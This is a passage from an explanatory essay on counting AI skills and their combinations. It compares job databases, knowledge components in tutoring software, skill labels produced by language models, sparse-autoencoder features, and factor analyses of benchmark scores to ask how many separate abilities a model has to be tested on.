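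Counting tasks instead of detailed activities adds duplicates, because each occupation has its own statement of a shared duty. It also adds composite skills, because some task statements describe several activities. Duplicates also raise the count in agent libraries. Kang and colleagues' filters removed 22% of the original listings, mostly copies, which cut the number of five-way combinations by 71%.

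Most of the operations in a skill file are parts of the skill, since an agent that deploys an application also has to check that it works. But some are alternative kinds, such as reusing a network and creating one. A tester who applied one formula to all 14 operations would therefore count some combinations that can't occur in a single run.

O\*NET's 35 skills and 41 general activities also differ in that the skills are traits and the activities are things people do. Combining them into one list of 76 would give 18.5 million combinations of five, 17 times the total for the two lists counted separately. Many of those combinations would count the same thing twice, since a person who gets information by interviewing someone is already using the listening skill.

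### What maintained lists are good for

Anyone can look up what is on these lists and how it got there, which they can't do for the "thousands of skills" in the argument against testing. O\*NET classes a task as core to an occupation if it scores at least 67% for relevance and 3.0 for importance. O\*NET also numbers and dates its releases, so a tester can state exactly which list a count came from. An earlier version of its *Task Statements* had 18,797 tasks, 41 fewer than the current one.

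Outsiders can also check how well people agree on where an item belongs. In a sample of 200 files from Kang and colleagues' library, all three experts gave the same verdict on the main category for 91.0% of files. They agreed on the subcategory for only 84.5%, even though there were just 18 subcategories.

Maintainers change how finely they divide their lists when their purpose requires it. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) announces a plan to expand the list of working conditions from 57 items to 81, including remote work and electronic monitoring of performance. Working conditions are not skills, but their combinations are counted the same way, and the number of five-way combinations would rise from 4.2 million to 25.6 million. O\*NET plans the change to describe modern workplaces better, and users can judge whether the new items do that.

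A list that suits one purpose can be a poor guide for another. O\*NET is meant to help people choose careers, so it leaves out skills such as deceiving an evaluator or recognising a test. Catalogues of attack techniques cover some of what it leaves out. Alibaba Cloud's lists of operations are useful for finding gaps in a skill's tests, but they contain only the operations in the skill's instructions, and an agent can also do things the instructions don't mention.

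## Three ways to let data decide what counts as one skill

The makers of job databases and skill libraries choose how finely to divide their lists, and researchers have tried to use data to make that choice. Designers of tutoring software compare lists of skills by how well they predict students' answers. AI researchers have asked language models to name the skills that questions require, and have looked for recurring units inside the models. These methods can show that one list suits a purpose better than another, but none has produced a single count of skills that holds for every purpose.

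### Skills as units of practice

Tutoring software tracks what each student has learned and uses that to choose the next problem. The unit it tracks is the knowledge component, which *Closing the loop* (Liu and Koedinger, 2017) defines as a fact, skill or principle that a student needs to get a problem step right. Designers label every step with the components it requires, so the software can count how often a student has practised each one.

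A learning curve plots the error rate against the number of practice attempts. If all the steps under one label need the same knowledge, the curve should fall smoothly. If the label covers an easy skill and a hard one, the curve is jagged, because the error rate at each attempt depends on which kind of problem came up. In one geometry course, students' first attempts were right 89% of the time when they had to find a circle's area from its radius, but only 72% of the time when they had to find the radius from the area. Suppose a tutor gave everyone two area problems, then a radius problem, then another area problem. Errors would jump from about 11% to 28% and drop back, which would be a reason to split "circle area" into two skills.

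To compare whole lists, researchers fit a statistical model to students' answers. The usual choice is the Additive Factors Model, which predicts the probability p that a student gets a step right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + sum over the skills k in the step of (β_k + γ_k × T_k)

Here θ is the student's general level, β_k is how easy the skill is at the start, γ_k is how much each practice attempt helps, and T_k is the number of attempts so far. Changing the list of skills changes which attempts count as practice for each skill, and therefore the predictions. DataShop, a Carnegie Mellon University data service for researchers, suggests that users adjust the "grain size" of their skills by merging or splitting them and checking which version fits the data better.

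Cen, Koedinger and Junker (2006), in *Learning Factors Analysis*, automated this search. Their program starts with a human-written list of skills and a set of features that might make problems harder. It splits, merges and adds skills to look for the list that predicts best. Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper (2012), in *Automated Student Model Improvement*, ran a version of the search on eleven datasets and, for at least ten of them, found lists that predicted better than the human-made ones.

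### 56, 58 or 66 skills in school geometry

In an older geometry dataset, the search treated finding a circle's area and finding its radius from its area as separate skills, but it made no such split for rectangles, triangles and parallelograms. Liu and Koedinger suspected that the difficulty lay in the square root needed to find the radius. If so, squares should show the same pattern. Squares did show it in newer data from 82 tenth-grade students, covering 72,404 problem steps. Students found a square's area correctly 86% of the time, but its side length from its area only 59% of the time.

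Liu and Koedinger then compared three lists. The shortest has one area skill per shape, the middle one separates the two directions for circles and squares only, and the longest separates them for every shape. In the table, prediction error is the typical error on problems the researchers held back when fitting the model. AIC and BIC are standard scores that combine fit with a penalty for longer lists. Lower values are better for all three measures.

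| Skills on the list | AIC | BIC | Prediction error | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 20,992 | 22,652 | 0.28208 | 3,819,816 |
| 58 | 20,857 | 22,551 | 0.28087 | 4,582,116 |
| 66 | 20,839 | 22,670 | 0.28104 | 8,936,928 |

The list of 58 skills has the best BIC and the lowest prediction error, but the list of 66 has the best AIC. The two scores favor different lists because BIC penalizes extra skills more heavily. Each extra skill adds two numbers to the model, its starting ease and its learning rate. For these, AIC adds a penalty of 4 points and BIC adds about 21, judging by the published scores. Going from 58 to 66 skills improves the fit by about 50 points, which is more than the total AIC penalty of 32 but far less than the BIC penalty of about 169. Choosing AIC over BIC therefore almost doubles the number of five-way combinations.

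The result also depends on the amount of data. If the eight splits reflect real but small differences, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the BIC penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. With roughly six times as many answers from similar students, BIC would probably favour the list of 66 as well. More data can therefore justify ever finer lists, unless someone decides how large a difference has to be to matter.

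Liu and Koedinger rely mainly on prediction error for held-back problems because it most closely matches the tutor's decision about which type of problem to give next. What counts as one skill therefore depends on what the skill definition is for. It also depends on the students, since a class that never struggled with square roots would give no reason to split them off as a separate skill.

They then tested the split in a classroom, which few studies of this kind do. They randomly assigned 115 students to a tutor that tracked five area skills or to a redesigned one that tracked seven. Among the 91 who finished, the group with the redesigned tutor improved from 64% to 85% on a test, and the other group improved from 58% to 73%. The redesigned tutor gave each student an average of 13.4 of the hard circle and square problems, compared with 5.75 for the original. But it also gave extra hints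 about square roots, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the split.

The search will also miss a better list if that list depends on a factor nobody has proposed, as Li, Cohen and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery*. The geometry data may contain such a factor. Rectangles also showed a gap between the two directions, which square roots can't explain, and none of the three lists separates the directions for rectangles without also separating them for triangles and parallelograms.

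### Labels from a language model

A language model can propose skills without an expert, but it tends to propose too many. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (Wang, Lin and Koedinger, 2025), GPT-4o-mini labeled 646 multiple-choice questions from a master's-level course on e-learning. It produced 569 different labels, so at least 492 of them applied to only one question each. For example, two questions about random assignment got separate labels because one label added the words "in experimental design". In *Small but Significant* (2025), the larger GPT-4o gave 614 different labels to 630 questions.

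Wang and her co-authors judged the labels by the tutoring standard, comparing them with 101 learning objectives that teachers had written. They also merged similarly worded labels, using three levels of strictness.

| List | Skills | Prediction error | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' objectives | 101 | 0.4206 | 7.9 × 10^7 |
| Model's labels | 569 | 0.4285 | 4.9 × 10^11 |
| Merged, strict | 511 | 0.4264 | 2.8 × 10^11 |
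| Merged, medium | 428 | 0.4259 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Merged, loose | 273 | 0.4270 | 1.2 × 10^10 |

The teachers' list predicted best with the fewest skills. When the researchers hold back a question, a label that applies only to that question can't help predict its answers, because the model has seen no other question with that label. Merging helped a little, but the best merged list closed only a third of the gap. Similar wording is evidently not a reliable sign that two questions need the same knowledge. The loosest merging also removed about 90% of the combinations left by the medium one while barely changing the prediction error, so predictive fit does little to narrow the possible number of combinations.

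Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, instead tested whether skill labels help a model solve problems. They had GPT-4 name one skill for each training question in two collections of maths problems, then group similar names under broader ones.

| Collection | Names before grouping | Names after grouping | C(N,5) before | C(N,5) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
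| GSM8K (school word problems) | about 500 | 22 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 26,334 |
| MATH (competition problems) | about 5,000 | 117 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^8 |

Before grouping, one geometry question was labeled with the skill "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", which would hardly ever apply to another question. After grouping, its label was "understanding of triangles". For a new question, GPT-4 picked a skill from the grouped list and then received solved examples of that skill.

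On MATH, GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the problems this way, compared with 42.2% when every question came with the same examples. Much of that gain didn't depend on fine labels. Examples from the same broad topic, such as algebra or geometry, gave 50.3%, and so did examples chosen only for being complex. Going from seven topics to 117 skills added about 3.6 points. On GSM8K the gain was just 1.3 points, from 93.0% to 94.3%, which could be chance with about a thousand test problems.

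The most useful level of detail also depended on the problems. When Didolkar and colleagues applied the GSM8K skills to other collections of word problems, they went back to the roughly 500 names that the labelling process had produced before grouping. Those collections make finer distinctions, and the 22 broad skills worked less well on them.

Grouping skills with a language model doesn't remove all the duplicates either. The paper lists 20 of the GSM8K names, including both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", and three more pairs that differ only in word order or a plural. Merging these four pairs leaves 16 names and reduces the five-way combinations from 15,504 to 4,368. Five of the remaining names are composite skills, such as "subtraction and division", whose parts are also listed separately. Removing them leaves 11 names and 462 combinations.

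Since each question has only one label, the lists also don't show which skills occur together. Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that maths problems often need secondary skills. In one failure, GPT-4 applied the right counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong.

### Labels that hardly separate anything

When researchers choose labels before examining the data, a label can end up applying to nearly every paper. Fang and colleagues took the 14 domains and 91 subskills of their taxonomy from human cognitive science, then had language models label 15,934 research papers with them. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the papers that studied the domain directly. Of 722 papers on attention, 717 had the label "selective attention", so the label distinguishes only five papers from the rest.

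Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that research is concentrated on a few subskills. That may be true of attention, where only 22% of papers had the label "sustained attention" and 9% "orienting attention". It is less convincing for literal meaning in language, where the labels for word meaning, sentence meaning and the meaning of longer passages each appeared in more than 84% of papers, and at least 62% of papers had all three. Almost any task involving text requires understanding all three, so the labels may not distinguish one paper from another.

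The labelling method could also have made the labels look more common than they are. Three language models labelled each paper. A domain normally needed the support of two of them, but the researchers pooled subskills from every model that had chosen the domain, so one model's choice may have been enough to assign a subskill. A fourth model handled the papers on which the three disagreed too much. Two human experts checked relevance and domains in a sample of 50 papers, but didn't check subskills.

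Some pairs of domains also overlap. Papers studied theory of mind and social reasoning together about 31 times as often as chance would predict. This may be partly because their definitions are similar, since theory of mind includes "perspective taking" and social reasoning includes "other-perspective inference".

The taxonomy's labels describe what researchers wrote about, not how models performed, so they can't establish how a tester should divide a model's abilities or how many skills to count. Dropping the ten near-universal subskills would cut the number of five-way combinations by 45%, from 46.5 million to 25.6 million, but nobody has shown that the remaining 81 are separate skills in models. The taxonomy is useful for finding neglected research topics.

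### Units inside the model

If labels from outside are unreliable, the model's own workings might contain a natural list. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long row of numbers called activations. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

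activations ≈ a fixed baseline + sum of (strength of pattern × pattern)

Training reduces the sum of the rebuilding error and a penalty for using many patterns at once. Researchers interpret a pattern, usually called a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, mentions of Einstein may activate one feature, and the phrase "make sure" may activate another. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so the method does not determine the number of features.

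In an early study, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. This was evidence against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues examined this systematically. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of items that can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries on the small language model GPT-2, doubling the size each time from 768 features to 98,304, and also studied two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 model.

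To check for completeness, the researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the rebuilding error fell, the feature had added new information, and if it rose, the smaller dictionary already contained much the same information. Testing every combination of features was impractical, so they used the similarity between patterns to estimate which features were new. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second dictionary were new, and the other 879 contained much the same information as features in the first. The error also kept falling with size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.21 for the second largest and 1.14 for the largest, so no size appeared complete.

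To check whether features could be divided further, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 patterns of a large dictionary. The Einstein feature split into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model saw only the descriptions of such parts, it picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the patterns, so the breakdown was incomplete.

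Larger dictionaries contain composites because composites reduce the penalty. For example, six features are enough for a model that represents three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then uses two of them at once. A dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, uses only one at a time, so its penalty is smaller even though it contains nothing new.

The number of combinations depends heavily on dictionary size, even for the same model. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary has 768 features and uses about 35 at a time, which gives about 10^60 combinations. The largest has 98,304 features and uses about 44 at a time, which gives about 10^165. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

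### The dispute over true features

Work published in 2026 has both supported and challenged this conclusion. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that some of the odd behaviour comes from the training goal. For example, a dictionary that best meets this goal never contains a feature that is active only when some other feature is. A "dog" feature alongside an "animal" feature that responds to every animal would break this rule, so training tends to reshape the general feature, perhaps into "animals other than dogs". For similar reasons, features can keep splitting without limit. A split may therefore come from the method rather than the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that results often differ between training runs, and that a method whose results vary in this way can't have found the true features. The textbook *From Approximation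 to Emergence* likewise warns against treating a dictionary as the one correct set of features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that true features may exist. They suppose that a model builds its activations from M basic features, using at most K at a time. They prove that any dictionary that describes the activations perfectly must sometimes use at least K features at once, and that one with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. Similarly, if you see a tree by a pavement every day, you might invent one word for the pair, but you would then need an awkward phrase for a tree on its own.

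The proof assumes that the basic features vary in strength independently, which is why its result differs from the example of the coloured shapes, where nine composite features, used one at a time, were enough. A single "blue square" feature can't represent both a faint blue with a clear square and the reverse. If features were simply on or off, the composites would work. Which description fits real models better is an empirical question.

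Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that small dictionaries find the most common basic features and that larger ones keep them. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into rows of numbers for uses such as search. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some general features that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries came back in the largest ones, as the theory predicts. This does not necessarily conflict with Dorrell's proof, because Peng and colleagues count a feature as found if there is a close match.

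These results are good evidence that the features aren't arbitrary, but they don't establish how many there are. The stable 70% is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues write that the true number is unknown and probably very large. Their experiments also don't show whether the pattern holds in models that write text or act as agents.

Even a complete list of features would not be a list of skills. A feature marks something about the text, such as a mention of Einstein or chess. A model can recognise that a text is about chess and still play badly. Researchers would have to work out which features a model uses to perform a task before they could infer anything about the number of skills from the number of features.

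### What a practice test for AI models would need

The tutoring method is more relevant to testers in that it uses data on success at tasks. But it measures how students learn, and a released model doesn't normally learn from one user's question to the next, so there is no learning curve to measure.

A developer could construct one from the copies of a model saved during training. The developer would need each copy's result on every question, not just its total score, and an estimate of how many training examples had used each skill. The estimate would be the hardest part, because a language model's training text doesn't come with skill labels, whereas tutoring software logs each practice attempt. The developer would also have to recalculate it for every rival list of skills, as tutoring researchers do with practice attempts.

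An experiment would be more direct. A developer could train one copy of a model on finding areas and an identical copy on finding radii, then test both copies on both kinds of problem. If training on one kind helped just as much with the other, that would be a reason to count them as one skill. The study that trained small models on Skill-Mix texts ran a similar test on combinations of skills and found that practice on some improved performance on others.

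Skills that improve together in training may still fail separately in use, so shared learning wouldn't prove that a tester can skip one of the two. For instance, long numbers might cause errors in square roots but not in multiplication. A tester needs to know whether success on one kind of task predicts success on the other under the conditions of real use. Finding out requires results from many models, or many versions of one model, under varied conditions. The tester also has to decide how large a difference matters, which depends on how much harm a missed failure could do.

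## How many separate abilities test scores reveal

Psychologists have long used test scores to work out how many mental abilities people have. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may measure the same ability. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same method to language models and usually find between one and five abilities instead of thousands.

### How ten scores become one number

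Suppose a few hundred people take ten tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Rescale the tests so that scores on each one vary equally from person to person, and count that variation, called variance, as one unit per test. The best one-number summary of a person is then their average score. With n tests that all correlate at r, the average accounts for this share of the total variance:

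share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

In the example, that is 8.2 units out of ten, or 82%. The rest is specific to single tests or comes from luck.

Now suppose five of the tests are verbal and five are arithmetic, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The overall average accounts for only 57% of the variance, and the gap between a person's verbal and arithmetic averages accounts for another 27%. It now takes two numbers to summarise a person's scores about as well as one did before.

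Factor analysis extends this to any pattern of correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the simplest form of the model, which in words is:

score on a test = sum over factors of (test's loading on the factor × test-taker's level on the factor) + error

Many researchers use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. To decide how many factors to keep, they often use parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that account for more variance than those found in random scores.

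The scores do not determine what the factors are. In the second example, researchers could describe people either by their overall level and their leaning towards words or numbers, or by a verbal ability and an arithmetic ability that correlate at about 0.38. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, and researchers switch between them by "rotating" the factors.

### One, seven or 180 human abilities

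The British psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, and proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated the factors so that each test depended mainly on one of them. This gave him seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number and memory. These abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor could still underlie them. His dispute with Spearman was therefore partly about how to describe the same scores.

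J. P. Guilford, another American psychologist, counted abilities by multiplying categories. He sorted mental tasks by four kinds of content (such as symbols or word meanings), five operations (such as memory or evaluation) and six kinds of product (such as relations or systems). He proposed a separate ability for each combination, for a total of 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. He later split one kind of content into visual and auditory, which added 30 abilities, and split memory into recording and retention, which added another 30 and brought the total to 180.

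Guilford and his colleagues reported evidence for nearly 100 of the 120 abilities, but they had rotated their factors towards the positions that his theory predicted. In 1973 John Horn and John Knapp applied the same procedure to randomly generated theories, which received about as much support as Guilford's. Guilford had also treated the abilities as independent, although tests of them generally correlated. For these reasons, few psychologists now treat the cells of his grid as separate abilities.

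In a 1993 survey, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and arranged the abilities in three layers. The top layer contains only g, the middle layer contains eight broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the bottom layer contains about 70 narrow ones. The number of abilities in his scheme therefore depends on the layer, just as the length of O\*NET's list of work activities depends on the level of detail.

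| Account of human abilities | N | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | 7 | 21 |
| Guilford, original grid | 120 | 190,578,024 |
| Guilford, second version | 150 | 591,600,030 |
| Guilford, last version | 180 | 1,488,847,536 |
| Carroll, broad abilities | 8 | 56 |
| Carroll, narrow abilities | about 70 | about 12 million |

### What the same method gives for language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second method that copes better with small samples gave nearly the same three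 factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is some evidence that the factors are not just a product of the statistical method.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The researchers described the three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

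Burnell and colleagues' largest factor explains only 33% of the variance, but much of the difference comes from rotation. Their tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above, a single overall score would explain 58%.

Newer analyses have used more models or more tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and parallel analysis allows up to three. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Kearns kept five factors in an analysis of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a single benchmark.

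Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and concluded that two factors describe the scores best. The first captures how models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others. The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition maths and searching the web.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Ways to combine two or more factors |
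|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | 1 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos had only 23% of the possible scores, because developers rarely report the same benchmarks. They found that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps, but these parts are small. One has four benchmarks and 42 models, and another has 13 benchmarks and six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so it isn't surprising that two factors cover most of the differences among them.

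The research group Epoch AI relies most heavily on a single factor. It combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one score, and estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the index's data accounts for about half the variance. A second component, barely larger than chance would produce, is high for models that do well on agent tasks but badly on vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

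### The case that little is left to combine

The argument against testing depends on a model having many separate skills to combine, but these results suggest it has few. Three factors form three pairs and one triple, and a tester could examine all four combinations in an afternoon.

Some benchmarks test many skills at once, and models' scores on them still largely follow the same few factors as their scores on exam questions. Fixing a fault in a large program, for example, takes dozens of the skills on any fine-grained list. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks, after fitting their method only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. If combinations of skills often produced surprises, scores on complicated tasks should differ from what the factors predict. If they don't, most of the billions of combinations would be redundant, and a tester who knew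 a model's level on three factors would know nearly everything that further tests could reveal. Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest that a small number of tasks could replace dozens or hundreds.

This is a serious argument about average performance, and it fits the composition experiments, in which results on some combinations predicted the average result on others. But it doesn't show that a model has only three abilities.

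### One factor, a thousand skills

Factors describe only how models differ from one another, so they can miss abilities that every model has. If all 84 models in a study can write a grammatical sentence, a grammar test has no variance and contributes nothing to any factor. The models still have that ability, and a task can still combine it with others. Krakauer similarly points out that benchmarks become useless for factor analysis when the best models all score near 100%.

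Even where models do differ, a single factor can result from many skills. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916 in reply to Spearman. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills, and each test draws on 800 of them at random and adds up the results. Any two tests then share about 640 skills, so their scores correlate at 640/800, or 0.8. Ten such tests would give the same correlations as the first example above, with one number accounting for 82% of the variance. A tester can't tell from the scores whether that number reflects one ability or 1,000 separate skills.

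A general factor can also come from something outside the tests. Among children aged six to sixteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size are correlated because all three increase with age. Release date has a similar effect on language models, because newer models are usually better at everything. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

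Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by analysing four benchmarks separately for each period. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun to specialise in reasoning. The later group has only four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size. Among his 4,395 models, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he allowed for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). By the formula above, a single overall score would still account for about half the variance across 19 tasks at this lower correlation. Size therefore explains part of the general factor in his data, but not most of it.

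Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The difference matters to testers because, if abilities are separate, a developer could raise a dangerous one without improving the rest, and testers watching the general factor would get no warning.

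### Why a rare ability leaves no trace

Two factors that explain 90% of the variance on 133 tests leave 10% unexplained, which is as much variance as 13 tests have. The tests could therefore also measure 13 abilities unrelated to either factor.

Parallel analysis would discard any ability that only one test measured. A test that correlates with no other test forms a factor that explains exactly one unit of variance, which is less than the leading factors in random scores explain. The procedure is sensible for finding patterns that several tests share, but it cannot distinguish an ability measured by a single test from noise.

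Most rare abilities would not have a test of their own. If only a few questions in a large benchmark needed a particular ability, it would barely affect the scores, just as a model's average barely changes when it always fails to use one particular pair of skills together.

### The choice of tests decides the number of factors

The number of abilities a researcher finds can depend on which tests people take. The earlier example of five verbal and five arithmetic tests gave two factors. If the same people took nine verbal tests and one arithmetic test, with the same correlations, the first factor would account for 75% of the variance and the second for only as much variance as 0.88 of a test. Parallel analysis would drop the second factor, so a researcher would report a single ability.

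Burnell and colleagues write that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included. They suggest that the HELM tasks, which were meant to cover many abilities, may measure only three, and that researchers need new kinds of task to find others. Ruan and colleagues likewise warn that their analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks they chose. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor it finds as a limitation of existing benchmarks and uses it to justify a new set of tests.

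The number of factors a study can detect also depends on how many models it tests. Kearns found five factors in 19 parts of one benchmark, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos found two in 133 benchmarks. With 4,395 models and 19 tests, the largest factor in random scores would account for as much variation as about 1.1 tests, so even small real factors stand out. With 29 models and 27 tests, as in Burnell and colleagues' study, it would account for as much as about 3.5 tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number best predicted missing scores, but their table of scores is three quarters empty and may not contain enough data to estimate a third factor. More data can justify a longer list of abilities, as with the geometry skills in tutoring software.

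The general factor, g, depends less on the choice of tests. Krakauer reports that in people, sets of tests built independently by different researchers give versions of g that correlate above 0.95. Among language models, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that some models are better than others across most existing benchmarks, but much less confident about how many smaller factors underlie that general difference.

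### Models that tie on the index

A single score can hide differences that matter for particular work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated versions of Epoch AI's index for separate subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 167 against 164 for GPT-6 Astra.

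Epoch AI then compared the successors of these models on tasks from its own work. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But when Epoch AI graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met that standard.

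A second factor might have predicted the direction of this gap, because Claude models have tended to do better on agent tasks than their general level suggests. But Claude models don't reliably have an advantage on this kind of work. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average of 65% for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The October comparison also used only 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An average gap of 17 points across 11 tasks is 187 points in total, and three or four tasks could account for all of them.

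Another list of tasks put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a commercial newsletter article, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, though they considered it weak at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. An employer choosing between the two models would need to know which list is closer to the work at hand. The index doesn't show this, and Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their field.

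### How well the factors predict new results

Whatever the factors are, they do predict scores left out of the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results, with a median error of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a harder test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points.

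These results are good given how much the scores themselves vary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different software can change a score by more than five points. For a rough estimate of a model's performance, a prediction is often about as useful as a published score from a different test setup.

The best number of factors depends on what one wants to predict. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* used three, although two factors, or more than three, sometimes predicted better. Kearns built a model in which size influences several abilities, and its estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than principal components did.

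A median error of 4.6 points also means half the errors are larger. Even a 4.6-point error matters for a model that rarely fails. If the method predicts a score of 95% and is off by that much, the true failure rate could be 0.4% or 9.6%, a 24-fold difference. An office assistant might be acceptable at either rate, but a system that controls machinery would not be.

Predictions about combinations have a further limit, because they need both the model's level on each factor and the test's loading on each factor, and the loadings come from other models that have already taken the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's results as an agent because weaker models had taken the same agent tests.

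Suppose a tester treated each of the 75 million five-way combinations of 100 skills as a separate test. With three factors, describing the levels of 84 models would take only 252 numbers, but describing the combinations would take about 226 million loadings. A developer who had those loadings could predict a new model's results from a handful of tests. Getting them would first require running every combination on several models, unless someone found a rule for calculating them from the skills in each combination, and factor analysis of test scores does not supply one.

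## What software testers do about combinations

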